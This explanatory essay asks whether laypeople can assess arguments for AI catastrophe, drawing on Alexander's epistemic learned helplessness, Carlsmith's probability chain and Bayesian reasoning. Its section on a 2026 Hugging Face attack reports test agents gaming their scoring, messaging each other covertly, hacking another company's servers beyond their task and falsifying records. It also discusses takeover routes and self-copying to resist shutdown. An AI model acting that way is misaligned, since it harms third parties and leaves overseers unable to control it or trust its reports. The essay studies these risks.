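# Epistemic learned helplessness and whether laypeople should assess AI risk arguments themselves

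## What is epistemic learned helplessness?

Epistemic learned helplessness means declining to change one's mind in response to an argument, because one knows that one cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the phrase in a January 2013 essay on LiveJournal, which he reposted with small edits in June 2019. He was writing mainly about ancient history, but the idea also applies to artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Most people who hear that argument have no training in the subject. They can try to work through it, or they can decline to let it change their minds, as Alexander does with new theories about the Bronze Age.

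An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Suppose a mechanic tells a car owner that timing belts in this make of engine need replacing after 60,000 miles, that the car has done 80,000, and that the belt therefore needs replacing. This argument is valid, but it is sound only if the premises are also true, and the engine might have a metal chain instead of a belt. Outside logic and mathematics, true premises usually make a conclusion likely rather than certain, so this report also calls an argument sound if its premises are true and really do support its conclusion. An argument is persuasive if people who hear it tend to end up believing it. A confident mechanic holding up a frayed belt could persuade the owner even if the engine never had a belt.

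The owner might look up the service schedule, open the bonnet and check each premise. This is direct assessment, which means judging a claim by working through the reasons offered for it. Or the owner might ask a second garage that has no chance of getting the job. The second garage's opinion is a proxy, an indirect sign of what is true, used instead of judging the argument. A layperson is anyone without specialist training in the argument's field, so a law professor is a layperson about car repair.

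### Alexander's essay

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott Alexander, 2013) opens with a friend in business who complained of being unable to find people to hire who had the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that people shown a valid argument should accept its conclusion even if they dislike it, and that much of the purpose of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, was to find or create people who do so. Alexander nodded along, but decided a few hours later that this was a terrible idea.

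The friend presumably meant "sound", since a valid argument from false premises proves nothing. The slip is easy to make, but it obscures the main problem, which is that listeners can't see whether an argument is sound and have only their experience of being persuaded to go on.

Alexander's objection starts from the fact that some people are much better at arguing than others. He expects that he could out-argue an average uneducated person on most topics, until that person could only protest that his argument fits together but is wrong anyway. Experts who have spent their lives honing a case could do the same to him, as he learned from experience. As a young man he read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who reinterpreted ancient history as a record of cosmic catastrophes, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. When he read the replies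 to the rebuttals, he felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and he kept changing his mind through several more rounds.

Alexander escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, not by finding better mainstream arguments. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories were incompatible. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a shift in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a wave thrown up by a meteor. Comparing them is a clever test because it needs no archaeology. At most one of four incompatible theories can be right, so a reader who found all four practically proven has been fooled at least three times. This shows that the reader accepts false arguments, but it doesn't show that a true argument would have felt no more convincing. For that, Alexander has to rely on his earlier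 changes of mind, when the historians' replies convinced him as thoroughly as the books they were answering, and no more lastingly.

He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to stop being gullible, so he sided with the professors. If someone now brings him a clever new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will admit that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

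It helps to separate the three claims in that story, because a person can accept one and reject the next.

One is that Alexander cannot discriminate in this field, meaning that he does not accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones. This is a factual claim about one person and one subject, and it could be false of other people. Some of the first readers thought it was false of themselves. In the comments under Alexander's post, celandine13 wrote that she had once been confused about "strong AI" (roughly, machines with general human-level intelligence). She read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and ended up with a picture she trusted well enough to get on with her life. She thought that most people of similar education could learn to do the same. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and who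 believed global warming was a hoax. Neither comment settles much, because we would expect people to feel able to judge whether or not they can.

Another claim is that if false arguments sound just as convincing to Alexander as true ones, then his finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. He should therefore keep his prior, the probability he gave the conclusion before he heard the argument.

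The last is a policy of keeping the conventional view, which does not quite follow from the other two. An argument that carries no information should leave a person's probability unchanged, but Alexander goes further and refuses to "admit even the slightest possibility" that the theorist is right. Also, not everybody's prior matches the professors' view. Alexander says an ordinary person carries out the policy by never accepting any belief that sounds weird, and remarks that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird. The policy can therefore protect bad beliefs as well as good ones, depending on where a person grew up.

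### How far the stance is meant to reach

Alexander applies epistemic learned helplessness much more narrowly than readers who sometimes take the essay as a general licence to ignore arguments. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the 2019 version, he trusts his own reason in most cases other than "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". Medicine is one such field for him. Someone once complained to him that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and almost immediately added that half or more of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks that doctors ignore the studies because so many are wrong, and that they are right to wait for repeated trials and for institutions to evaluate them.

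He recommends much more epistemic learned helplessness for other people than for himself. He thinks that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, "taking ideas seriously" (following an argument wherever it leads and living by the conclusion) is the wrong strategy, or at least the last skill a person should learn. The 99% figure is rhetorical and not based on a study. He adds that he is glad some people lack epistemic learned helplessness, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

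The repost omits a passage from 2013 that is perhaps the most honest in the piece. In it, Alexander describes being frightened by *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream dietary advice. The book made a strong case that the medical establishment could be badly wrong, and he had no good way to tell whether this was another Velikovsky or a real failure of the institutions he relied on. Siding with the professors works for questions about the Bronze Age, but it helps much less when the question is whether to trust the professors.

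In a later post, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he attacks something that looks a lot like his own policy. He recalls believing as a teenager in a lost civilisation of the Atlantis kind, and learning to scuba dive and seeing the "underwater pyramids". The sceptics he consulted called believers stupid or racist and never explained the pyramids, which he estimates set him back about five years. Again he noticed that the Atlantis books disagreed, some placing the continent in the Atlantic, others in the Pacific or Antarctica. But this time he also assessed the evidence directly and successfully, learning enough geology to see how natural processes make rocks that look built. The post criticises people who treat looking at the evidence as a fault in itself. He thinks that questions on which experts agree are good practice, because a person can reason independently and then check the answer. The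 two pieces are just about compatible, because a person can examine an argument for practice without letting it decide what they believe.

### Where the name comes from

Alexander borrowed "learned helplessness" from experimental psychology. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier gave eight harnessed dogs 64 electric shocks each, which a dog could end by pressing a panel with its head. Eight other dogs received shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. Eight more received no shocks at this stage. A day later, they put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping a barrier. Six of the eight dogs whose panels had done nothing failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of the dogs with working panels. A week later, five of those six dogs still failed every time. Seligman and Maier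 proposed that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock.

Alexander's case resembles that of the dogs. He learned that his efforts to evaluate pseudohistory made no difference to whether he ended up with the truth, and he stopped trying. But the dogs were making a mistake, because they applied a lesson that was true in the harness to a box where jumping would have saved them. Alexander's helplessness is supposed to be accurate, and it is accurate only for subjects where his efforts to evaluate arguments make no difference. Someone who learns from books about Atlantis that arguments are useless, and then applies that lesson to a subject where careful reading would have worked, makes the same mistake as the dogs.

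Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, reversed the original psychological account of learned helplessness on the basis of later brain research, most of it in rats. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged exposure to something painful, and that animals can learn that they have control. A commenter called komponisto made a loosely similar complaint about Alexander's essay in 2013, arguing that ordinary people are unmoved by arguments by default, without needing bad experiences first. Experiments on rats are poor evidence about how people handle arguments, and Alexander took only a name from this research. Still, whether people acquire the stance through bad experiences or start out with it affects how much credit it deserves as a considered policy.

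### What it is not

Epistemic learned helplessness can be hard to tell from closed-mindedness from the outside, because in both cases a person hears a strong argument and doesn't change their mind. The closed-minded person is sure the argument must be bad, while Alexander admits that it looks good but doesn't trust his ability to judge it. A rough test is whether the person responds the same way to welcome conclusions. Someone who really can't judge arguments about diet should be as unmoved by a brilliant case for chocolate as by a brilliant case against it. Someone who doubts their judgment only when the conclusion is unpleasant is using that doubt to excuse closed-mindedness.

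Suspending judgement is also different, because it means having no view, whereas Alexander thinks the historians are right. The writer Chris Hallquist commented in 2013 that he finds it easy to leave a question open when he has read one side and lacks the time to read the other. He suspected that Alexander finds this hard, and that advice for people who believe the last thing they read may not suit everyone else.

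Alexander wondered whether he had only rediscovered compartmentalisation, which means accepting a belief but keeping it separate from the rest of one's thinking and conduct. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Alexander praises clever people for not living by the simulation argument, according to which we may well be living in a computer simulation, even though he has never heard a coherent answer to it. One commenter replied that the argument had moved him from about 0% to about 60%, with no effect on his life beyond livelier debates. This commenter accepted the argument but kept it separate from the rest of his life, whereas Alexander does not accept Velikovsky's arguments in the first place.

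Epistemic learned helplessness is most easily confused with deference to experts, because the essay presents them together. But someone who refuses to be persuaded by an argument still has to decide what to believe, and adopting the experts' view is only one option. People also defer without being helpless, as when a structural engineer takes a colleague's word about a bridge to save time. And a person can be helpless when there are no experts to defer to, or when the experts contradict each other.

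### Why AI risk is a hard case

That last possibility roughly describes a layperson's position on AI. In ancient history, Alexander found nearly all the professors on one side and a few rival cranks on the other, but prominent people disagree widely about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, starting with 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. Two of the field's most eminent researchers also differ. Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers gut feeling. Surveys narrow the spread but don't remove it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its polls of thousands of AI researchers gives a median of 5% in 2023 for something like human extinction, and 10% on one version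 of the question.

It is unclear who the experts are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the respondents who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried. Studying the arguments may show people that the danger is real, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and we can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment. Some of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposed public statements, traces the disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, partly to whether arguments about extinction have any testable content.

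The conclusion also sounds strange. A machine that escapes its makers, copies itself, resists being switched off and kills everyone is exactly the kind of idea that a sensible person's distrust of weird beliefs should reject. Yet the people warning about it are no longer outsiders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI development could outrun human ability to understand or control the results. Distrusting weird ideas and trusting prestigious people used to lead to the same answer, but on AI risk they can conflict.

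The arguments can also be very long. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* notes that Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI are mostly scattered through 1.2 to 1.4 million words of essays. The book under review, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares in 2025, is much shorter, and the reviewer was glad to have most of the case in one place. But the short version leaves disputed steps unresolved, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) identifies three. A layperson can finish the book in a weekend and still not know whether specialists would accept its premises.

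Finally, Alexander loses nothing if he is wrong about the Early Bronze Age. But if laypeople dismiss a true warning about AI, they may help cause the disaster, and if they accept a false one, they may give up medicines and wealth that AI would have brought. That seems like a reason to examine the argument more closely, but not a reason to think it sound. Enormous stakes are also what make some of the arguments on Alexander's list persuasive. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Alexander is glad that nobody pays. But a median estimate of 5% from thousands of researchers is not a minute chance, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks.

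## What would a layperson have to judge in the case for AI catastrophe?

The argument a layperson would have to judge usually goes roughly like this. Companies will build AI systems much more capable than people. Developers can't fully control what those systems end up aiming for, so some will have goals nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and very hard to reach after a shutdown, so these systems will have reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. People may fail to correct this in time, and could then lose control for good.

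This argument takes a minute to follow but much longer to judge, because one step is about how training works, another is about what firms and governments will do, and a couple depend on what an ambiguous word means.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into premises and estimated a probability for each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. They make and carry out plans. They understand the world well enough to see what power over people would do for them. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

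| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | What judging it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Technical forecasting |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Technical knowledge and some economics |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technical knowledge |
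| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Forecasting and judgement about institutions |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Judgement about institutions and conflict |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral judgement |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

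Anyone can check the multiplication. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the answer to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to just under 2%. No single change looks unreasonable, since it is hard to say whether premise 3 deserves 30% or 50%, but together they move the answer more than sixfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates himself, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

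The premises divide less neatly by expertise than the table suggests. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 2 are mostly technical, though it sounds like economics and a lay reader will probably accept it, since firms clearly want capable AI. Collections of narrow tools might do most of the useful work, without any single system that plans and understands its situation. Premise 4 sounds technical but depends heavily on whether regulators and competing companies respond to earlier, smaller failures, which a civil servant might judge better than a machine-learning researcher. Premise 5 requires a sense of how societies behave under attack. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would fall far short of ending human control.

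Multiplying the premises' probabilities also has problems that a layperson can understand without knowing anything about AI. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower number. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%. People also find it hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true. If AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, a lot would already have gone wrong, and premise 5 should look more likely than it does today. Carlsmith raises both worries himself. To check his estimate, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

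Shortening the argument can mislead in the opposite direction by hiding how many things have to go wrong. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a version with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise contains most of what Carlsmith spreads over premises 3, 4 and 5.

It also matters which outcome is divided into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli complains that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates, because it treats catastrophe as what needs explaining and safety as the default. Eli compares this to an objection from Nate Soares, who thinks of the risk as having many separate routes. Suppose that lasting safety requires five things to go right, and that each has an 80% chance given the ones before. Then the chance of safety is only 33%. Someone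 could find both these figures and Carlsmith's plausible without noticing that the first set implies a 67% chance of failure and the second a 5% chance of catastrophe. Doing the arithmetic can expose the inconsistency, but deciding which set of figures is better takes further judgment.

### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a conditional claim instead of multiplying probabilities. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that is better than humanity at practically every mental task) using anything like present methods, everyone will die. The reader therefore doesn't need to forecast whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

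The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows. Developers can't choose what an AI system ends up wanting, because they grow it through training and don't design it part by part. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but humans still invented contraception. A superintelligence with similarly skewed preferences would use the Earth's resources in ways that leave no room for people, and it would win any fight. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how this would happen, but they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves.

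Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares are all alarmed, so their disagreement helps show what a reader has to decide. They disagree mainly about premises 3 and 5, to which Carlsmith gave 40% each and which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as close to certain once superintelligence exists. The book relies heavily on analogies to persuade, and a careful layperson can make some progress in judging these. Carlsmith discusses a popular one, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control a good deal of how they train AI. He still finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering, and how far it holds is a technical question.

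### Two words to watch

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, considers AI catastrophe a reasonable concern, and that makes her list of holes in the argument more interesting than an opponent's would be. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins with the idea of a goal. Consider this short argument:

- Useful AI systems will pursue goals.
- Anything that pursues a goal has reason to seize whatever resources would help.
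- So useful AI systems will have reason to seize resources.

The argument's two premises rely on different senses of "pursue a goal", though both sound right and the argument looks valid. The first is plausible when the phrase means something like reliably tidying a house, and the second when it describes a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whatever action best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. Grace imagines a spectrum from a thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Firms have good reasons to build things somewhere along that spectrum, but not obviously at the far end, since a customer who wants a tidy house would rather the machine didn't look for novel ways to tidy it.

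A lay reader can see this gap once somebody points it out, but spotting it unprompted is much harder because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. A reader who sees the gap still has to judge whether it matters. That depends on what kind of system training tends to produce, which Grace says she doesn't know.

The word "intelligence" causes similar trouble. Grace doubts that being smarter than any person would make an AI more powerful than humanity, as the argument assumes. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that power comes from shared knowledge and from living among millions of cooperating people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than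 people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so their need for both may only slow the danger down. But if "superintelligence" means being better than people at everything, including strategy and persuasion, then "it would outwit us" is true almost by definition. The dispute is then about whether anyone will build such a system, which a reader who has agreed that it would outwit us may not notice.

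One of Grace's tests of the argument requires no technical knowledge. She replaces AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, their goals don't match human welfare, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet people don't generally expect corporations to end the world. The comparison shows that the argument about AI needs to explicitly rely on differences between AI and corporations. It doesn't refute the argument, because corporations consist of people and may not be clever or consistent enough to be so dangerous.

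Another of her objections shows the limits of that kind of common-sense testing. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose is also badly wrong, but that AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A layperson may well find this reply decisive. But Grace herself raises the possibility that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its trainers want. Whether her reply succeeds depends partly on how likely that is, which nobody can judge from pictures of faces.

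Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her points, or that they no longer apply if the original argument is stated slightly differently. A lay reader who has agreed with the argument, then with Grace, and then with the reply to Grace is in roughly the same position as Alexander when he read Velikovsky and his critics.

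### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a new species. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed nearly everything. Narayanan's accompanying slides separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor that uses one is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow process of people adopting the product and adapting to it. A model's test scores are weak evidence of whether products that use it will be useful. An Aalborg University course page summarises their view as being that AI's effects will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

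If this is right, it mainly makes Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 less likely, because slow change gives people time to notice failures and fix them. To judge it, a reader would need to know how earlier technologies spread and how well regulators kept up, which an economic historian is better placed to assess than a programmer. The reader would also need to check the logic. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems fair, since a slow start could lead to very different outcomes. The sceptics also use an ambiguous word, "normal". In a review on the site Jotwell, a law scholar admires it as a slogan but expects people to misread it. A casual reader could take it to mean that nothing much will happen, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe.

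### Popular arguments against the risk

Most people will never read Grace, and will meet objections in newspapers instead. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three common objections, wrote them out as premises and conclusions, and found all three wanting. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

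One objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this, and noted that politicians kept passing laws about deepfakes while the debate about extinction grew. But a layperson judging how large the risk is can set this objection aside without that evidence, because a warning can be true even if it distracts from other harms.

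Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless, malicious or foolish, so we should work on those failings and not worry about superintelligence. Anyone can follow the logic of Swoboda and colleagues' reply. If "human failing" means only obvious recklessness, it leaves out some dangers, such as separate teams making reasonable choices that combine badly. A definition broad enough to cover every bad outcome of human decisions doesn't help us decide what to do, and preventing the relevant failings may well require studying the superintelligence scenarios.

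The remaining objection, and the one most people think of first, is that we could refuse to build a superintelligence or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues consider intervention both before and after one exists. Beforehand, people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the 2023 pause. Afterwards, they argue, a superintelligence would foresee a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere. This second argument is less secure than it sounds because it relies on defining a superintelligence as better than us in virtually every domain. Anyone who shares Grace's doubts about intelligence and power will think that definition assumes too much. Swoboda and colleagues also chose these objections for their popularity, so a reader who sees them rebutted has learned little about the stronger ones from Grace or from Narayanan and Kapoor.

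### What the Hugging Face attack changed

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on the middle of Carlsmith's argument came from theory or small experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs how this happened. One of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, another research group.

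OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be beaten in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way within a week.

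Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have just handed it in. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked, and gained the ability to run their own code on its servers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had also faked parts of those records, apparently as small tests.

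This replaces much of the speculation about premises 1 and 2 with observation. In 2022, Grace described what the world might look like if her doubts were right. In one scenario, demand was mostly for systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about. By 2026, a leading company was running tens of thousands of agents that planned, divided up work and recognized that stolen passwords would be useful. METR did not compare them with the best human hackers, so the attack alone doesn't establish everything in premise 1. But it would now be reasonable to treat both premises as settled. Doing so while keeping Carlsmith's other 2021 figures gives an overall probability of about 10%.

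In the middle of the argument, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats "some systems will develop misaligned goals" and "misaligned systems will seek power to achieve them" as separate claims, and the attack bears on both. Nobody told the agents to gain access to another company's servers. Their goal was only a passing score, and they sought access because it looked useful for getting one, as the theory predicts. Grace had suggested that systems with short-term goals would have little reason to attempt large schemes. That now looks too optimistic about break-ins, though it may still be right about taking over the world. Premise 3, however, is a comparison, and the attack shows only that one company failed to build well-behaved agents, not how hard it would have been to succeed. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it never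 meant to release.

The events also bear on whether people correct such problems in time. An agent had already gained administrator access to the same package store on 26 June. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents were leaving each other messages again. But Hugging Face did shut them out on 13 July, and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. Carlsmith had expected failures of rising severity that people might contain and learn from, and the events so far fit that expectation. They fit less well with the idea that slow adoption protects us, because they happened during a test, before these agents were doing anyone's job in the wider economy.

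Premise 5 is still a forecast. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She describes a possible route, in which agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and end up controlling systems that governments depend on. One commenter thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to finish the task, and another wondered why nobody had unplugged the internet. Cotra knows the evidence better than almost anybody, but there is no agreed way to measure how close the attack came to a takeover, and each stage of her route is another premise that a layperson would have to judge.

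METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are probably the two things readers would most want to know. The investigators also could not read all the evidence themselves, because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (chunks of text about the length of a short word). They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. They found mistakes in its work, and METR could not rule out that it had lied to them.

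## How much evidence is an argument you cannot rebut?

Suppose a layperson reads the case for AI catastrophe, finds it convincing and can't see anything wrong with it. She can treat her reaction the way a doctor treats a test result. It is evidence for the claim only if it occurs more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

Alexander thinks an argument about ancient history is no evidence to him, even if he cannot rebut it, because false arguments on the subject convince him as easily as true ones. He says the correct Bayesian action is to stick with his prior. This is a mathematical claim, so we can check it.

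### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after making an observation. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because in twenty equally likely cases the claim would be true in one and false in nineteen. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose our reader gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance beforehand, and that arguments of this kind convince her 80% of the time when their conclusions are true and 60% of the time when they are false. The ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio gives 1.33 to 19, or a probability of about 6.6%. If false conclusions convinced her only 20% of the time, the ratio would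 be 4 and her probability should rise to about 17%. The table adds a few more invented cases.

| Convinces her if true | Convinces her if false | Likelihood ratio | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 51% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 3.8% |

The readers in the first four rows find true conclusions equally convincing. They differ only in how often they fall for false ones, which nobody can feel while reading a good argument.

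Alexander's claim is correct only for the first row. A reader who does even slightly better than chance should change their estimate a little, but perhaps only from 5% to 6.6%, which would hardly change anybody's plans. So his advice is nearly right for a poor judge of arguments, and experiments can measure how poor real readers are.

Alexander's experience with the cranks is informative even though we don't know how often true theories would have convinced him. If polished false theories convince someone 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio from being convinced is at most 100/75, or about 1.33, because true theories can't convince that person more than 100% of the time. A high enough rate of being fooled is therefore enough to show that being convinced is weak evidence. But the rate has to be for the same kind of argument. Velikovsky's success with a young Alexander is little evidence of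 how often a short argument on a familiar subject would fool him.

The result in the last row of the table could happen, though it looks perverse. If defenders of a false theory polish their case for decades while professors don't bother to reply, a brilliant argument in that field may be evidence against its conclusion. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives the simplest example, in which a statement from someone we believe to be a liar makes us think the opposite more likely.

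Alexander's version also skips a step. He compares false arguments with true ones, but Bayes' rule requires comparing false and true *conclusions*, and people make plenty of bad arguments for true conclusions. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, a ratio of 2. If half the arguments for true claims are sound and none of the arguments for false claims are, then arguments for true claims convince her 60% of the time and arguments for false ones 40%, so the ratio for the claim itself is only 1.5. Even a reader who judges arguments fairly well learns less from them about the world than she might expect.

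Several weak arguments can together shift a belief considerably. Five independent arguments with a ratio of 1.33 each would take our reader from 5% to about 18%. Hahn and colleagues plot this kind of accumulation from a starting belief of 40%. The belief stays at 40% if the ratio is exactly 1, however much evidence arrives, and rises if the ratio is higher. This calculation assumes that the arguments are independent. Five essays on AI risk that share their premises are closer to one argument than to five, and a reader who missed an ambiguous use of "goal" in the first will probably miss it in the rest.

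Her prior may already reflect the argument, too. If she took her 5% from a survey of AI researchers, many of them had presumably heard a similar argument before they answered. If she then raised her estimate because the argument convinced her, she would be counting it twice.

### Finding no flaw

The second half of the observation, "I found no flaw in it", has the form of what logic textbooks call an argument from ignorance, which they usually list as a fallacy. The standard example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

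The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) that the textbooks are wrong to condemn the form. They treat an argument as a claim plus some evidence for it. Its strength depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The argument that a drug is safe because tests found no toxic effects has the same form as the ghost argument, but it can be a good one, because a proper test would probably have revealed any toxic effect. Our tests for ghosts aren't that sensitive, and most of us also start out thinking ghosts unlikely.

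A reader's failure to find a flaw in an argument is stronger evidence that the argument is sound if she is good at spotting flaws. Suppose that half the arguments she meets are flawed. A specialist might spot the flaw in 90% of the bad ones and wrongly suspect one in 10% of the good ones. If the specialist looks hard and finds nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed drops from 50% to 10%. A layperson with the same rate of false alarms might spot only 20% of real flaws. If she also looks hard and finds nothing, the chance drops only to 47%.

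Hahn and Oaksford apply the same method to slippery slope arguments, which matter here because the case for AI catastrophe is also a chain of steps leading to a terrible outcome. Their example of a weak one is that banning automatic weapons would be the first step towards a communist state. It is weak because the ban is so unlikely to lead to that outcome, and an argument of the same form with more probable steps would be perfectly good. An argument's strength also depends on how much people care about the outcome. "Legalising cannabis will increase heroin use" is a stronger reason against legalising than "legalising cannabis will increase listening to reggae", even if both are equally likely. But the severity of an outcome affects only how strong a reason it gives for acting, not how probable it is.

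In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the same two psychologists treat the traditional fallacies in general as forms of argument that can be weak or strong depending on their content. They don't claim to have a complete theory of argument strength. Their approach shows a layperson which numbers matter but doesn't supply them. If she overrates her ability to spot flaws, she will get the wrong answer even if she does the arithmetic correctly.

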